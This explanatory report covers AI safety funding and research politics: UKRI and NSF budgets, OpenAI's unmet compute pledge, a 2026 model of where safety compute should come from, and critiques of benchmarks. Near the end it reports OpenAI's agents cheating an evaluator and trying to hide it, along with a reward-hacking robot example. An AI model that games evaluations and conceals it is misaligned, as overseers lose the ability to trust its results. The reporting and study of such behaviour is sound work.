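Public science agencies spend far more on AI than the institutes do, mostly to make it useful. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years. Its priorities include explainable AI and systems that keep a person in charge of decisions, which would help with both present harms and loss of control. In August 2026, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $100 million for regional hubs that give researchers access to AI computing (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*).

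The NSF also made the clearest cut to research on present harms. In April 2025, three months after Trump took office, it cancelled hundreds of grants that no longer matched its priorities, and named diversity and misinformation among the subjects affected. Researchers who study discrimination or false information lost public money because the new government objected to their subjects, not because of concern about extinction from AI.

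Companies rarely reveal how much they spend on safety. In 2023 OpenAI promised its team working on superintelligence 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. By the time *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the team had never received close to that amount, OpenAI had disbanded it. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called that year for companies to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety and ethics. Any such share would be hard to check, because research that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable too.

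Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks which use of computing power a company should cut if it does more safety research. The November paper models a company that starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, an assumed 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. Taking more from customers worsens their service now, while taking it from capability research delays both better models and the day when that research ends and its chips can serve customers.

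The better source of computing power therefore depends on how much customers would gain on that day. In Gan's main case, it should come from capability research if customers would end up with less than 63.5% of the computing power, and from customers if they would end up with more. The choice also depends on how much a company already spends on research. In one frontier company's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of computing costs are for uses other than serving paying customers, and at that level capability research is the better source in either case.

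Gan ran the model for two people, one who thinks the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75% and one who thinks it is 25%. If customers give up about two months' worth of service to fund safety research, most of it early on, the risk falls from 75% to 51% for the first person and from 25% to 14% for the second. In both cases the cumulative hazard, which is −ln(1 − p) for a probability p, roughly halves, from 1.39 to 0.71 and from 0.29 to 0.15. The dividing line between the two funding sources is the same for both people, so they could agree on who should fund the research.

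They might still disagree about whether to make the trade at all. The same halving would take the sceptics' 0.12% estimate in the 2023 forecasting study to 0.06%, and a sceptic could easily think that too small a gain for two months of service. The model's figures for danger are also judgments, not estimates from data. Gan took them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

### What moved each budget

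| Change | What came before it | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and the US found institutes, 2023 | ChatGPT, the pause letter, the extinction statement | Expert warnings, with national ambition in Britain |
| Britain drops "safety" and bias, February 2025 | Labour's election win in 2024, Trump's return | Change of government |
| US renames its institute, June 2025 | Trump's return | Change of government |
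| NSF cancels grants, April 2025 | Trump's return | Change of government |
| US seeks $28 million for its centre, by June 2026 | Rivalry with China, and AI's growing skill at hacking | Security and trade policy |
| Coefficient passes $1 billion, 2026 | Faster AI progress, shorter forecasts | Expert opinion |
| Britain adds £120 million, October 2026 | Break-ins by AI agents | The break-ins |

The last row has the best evidence of the government decisions. Britain had published a flat budget to 2030, but ministers pledged more within a year. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the increase to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Another explanation is that the new chancellor, John Healey, a former defence secretary, might have favoured security spending anyway. The American request cannot have been a response to the break-ins, because officials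 made it before the companies disclosed them.

### How the dispute affects what researchers study

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who has worked on AI since before the current boom, thinks the AI winters shaped academics' choices. In those earlier periods, the field lost its reputation and much of its funding after researchers failed to keep grand promises. He says academics learned to prefer rigorous results in the present to predictions about the future. He remembers three groups at the 2017 Asilomar meeting on AI: people from industry, academics like himself, and futurists. The first thing one futurist asked him was when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen.

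This caution, which resembles climate scientists' tendency to err on the side of least drama, kept academics from repeating the earlier mistake, but it probably also left the study of extreme risks to philanthropists and companies. Conitzer, who was himself writing about self-improving AI in 2026, says the groups have since become harder to tell apart, because AI can already do so much that worrying about it takes little speculation.

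Sceptics say they are now the outsiders. Salvaggio, an artist and researcher, compared attending a conference on artificial general intelligence to sitting through another religion's service. He found the people there friendly and sincere, but noticed that those who raised doubts first apologised for sounding like sceptics, and that anyone who pressed the point seemed unhelpful. This is one person's impression, and his view that evidence of progress towards general AI was weak has become harder to defend since October 2025, but his complaint about the meetings does not depend on that view.

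Conitzer's account of a meeting in October 2026 suggests that such groups are slower to reach basic questions. The safety nonprofit FAR.AI asked his working group for a list of conditions under which companies should let AI improve itself. One participant could not imagine any reasonable list and left. The rest filled a spreadsheet with conditions, from repairing weaknesses in computer networks to stopping AI from seizing most of the universe with space probes. They soon found that they disagreed about what counted as self-improvement and what would happen if it worked, which are questions that sceptics such as Arvind Narayanan tend to ask first.

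Funders also respond to how people argue. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant because of the recipient's public statements. The company that runs its grant rounds says it does not want to support work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI. Such a rule can protect honest debate, but applicants who depend on a few donors may read it as advice to keep quiet.

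### Criticism that helped and criticism that delayed

Sceptics' criticism of tests has improved research on capabilities. In 2021 Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues argued that no fixed set of questions could measure general ability, whatever the test's name implied. Others suspected that models had seen the answers in training. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI checked this by writing about a thousand new arithmetic problems like those in a popular school-level test and keeping them private. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, which suggested that they had partly memorised the old ones. The strongest models did about as well on both.

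The sceptics were therefore right about the test but wrong about the best models. Other developers have since built tests from private or newly written questions. Andrew Bean and colleagues extended the criticism in 2025 by having experts review 445 language-model tests. Only 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models, which means many of the reported differences could have been due to chance.

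Clear cases of criticism delaying research that people later needed are harder to find. The best candidate is work on AI systems that cheat. In 2015 Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and many researchers agreed. The next year Dario Amodei and colleagues described how a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might shut its eyes. But the field stayed small, and a rough estimate put worldwide spending on AI safety at about $9 million in 2017. In 2026 OpenAI's agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, the same kind of failure in far more capable systems.

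Ridicule was probably only one reason for the delay. Models in 2017 could do hardly anything dangerous, so more funding might have paid mostly for theoretical work. It could also have paid for better test environments, which researchers could have built without stronger models.
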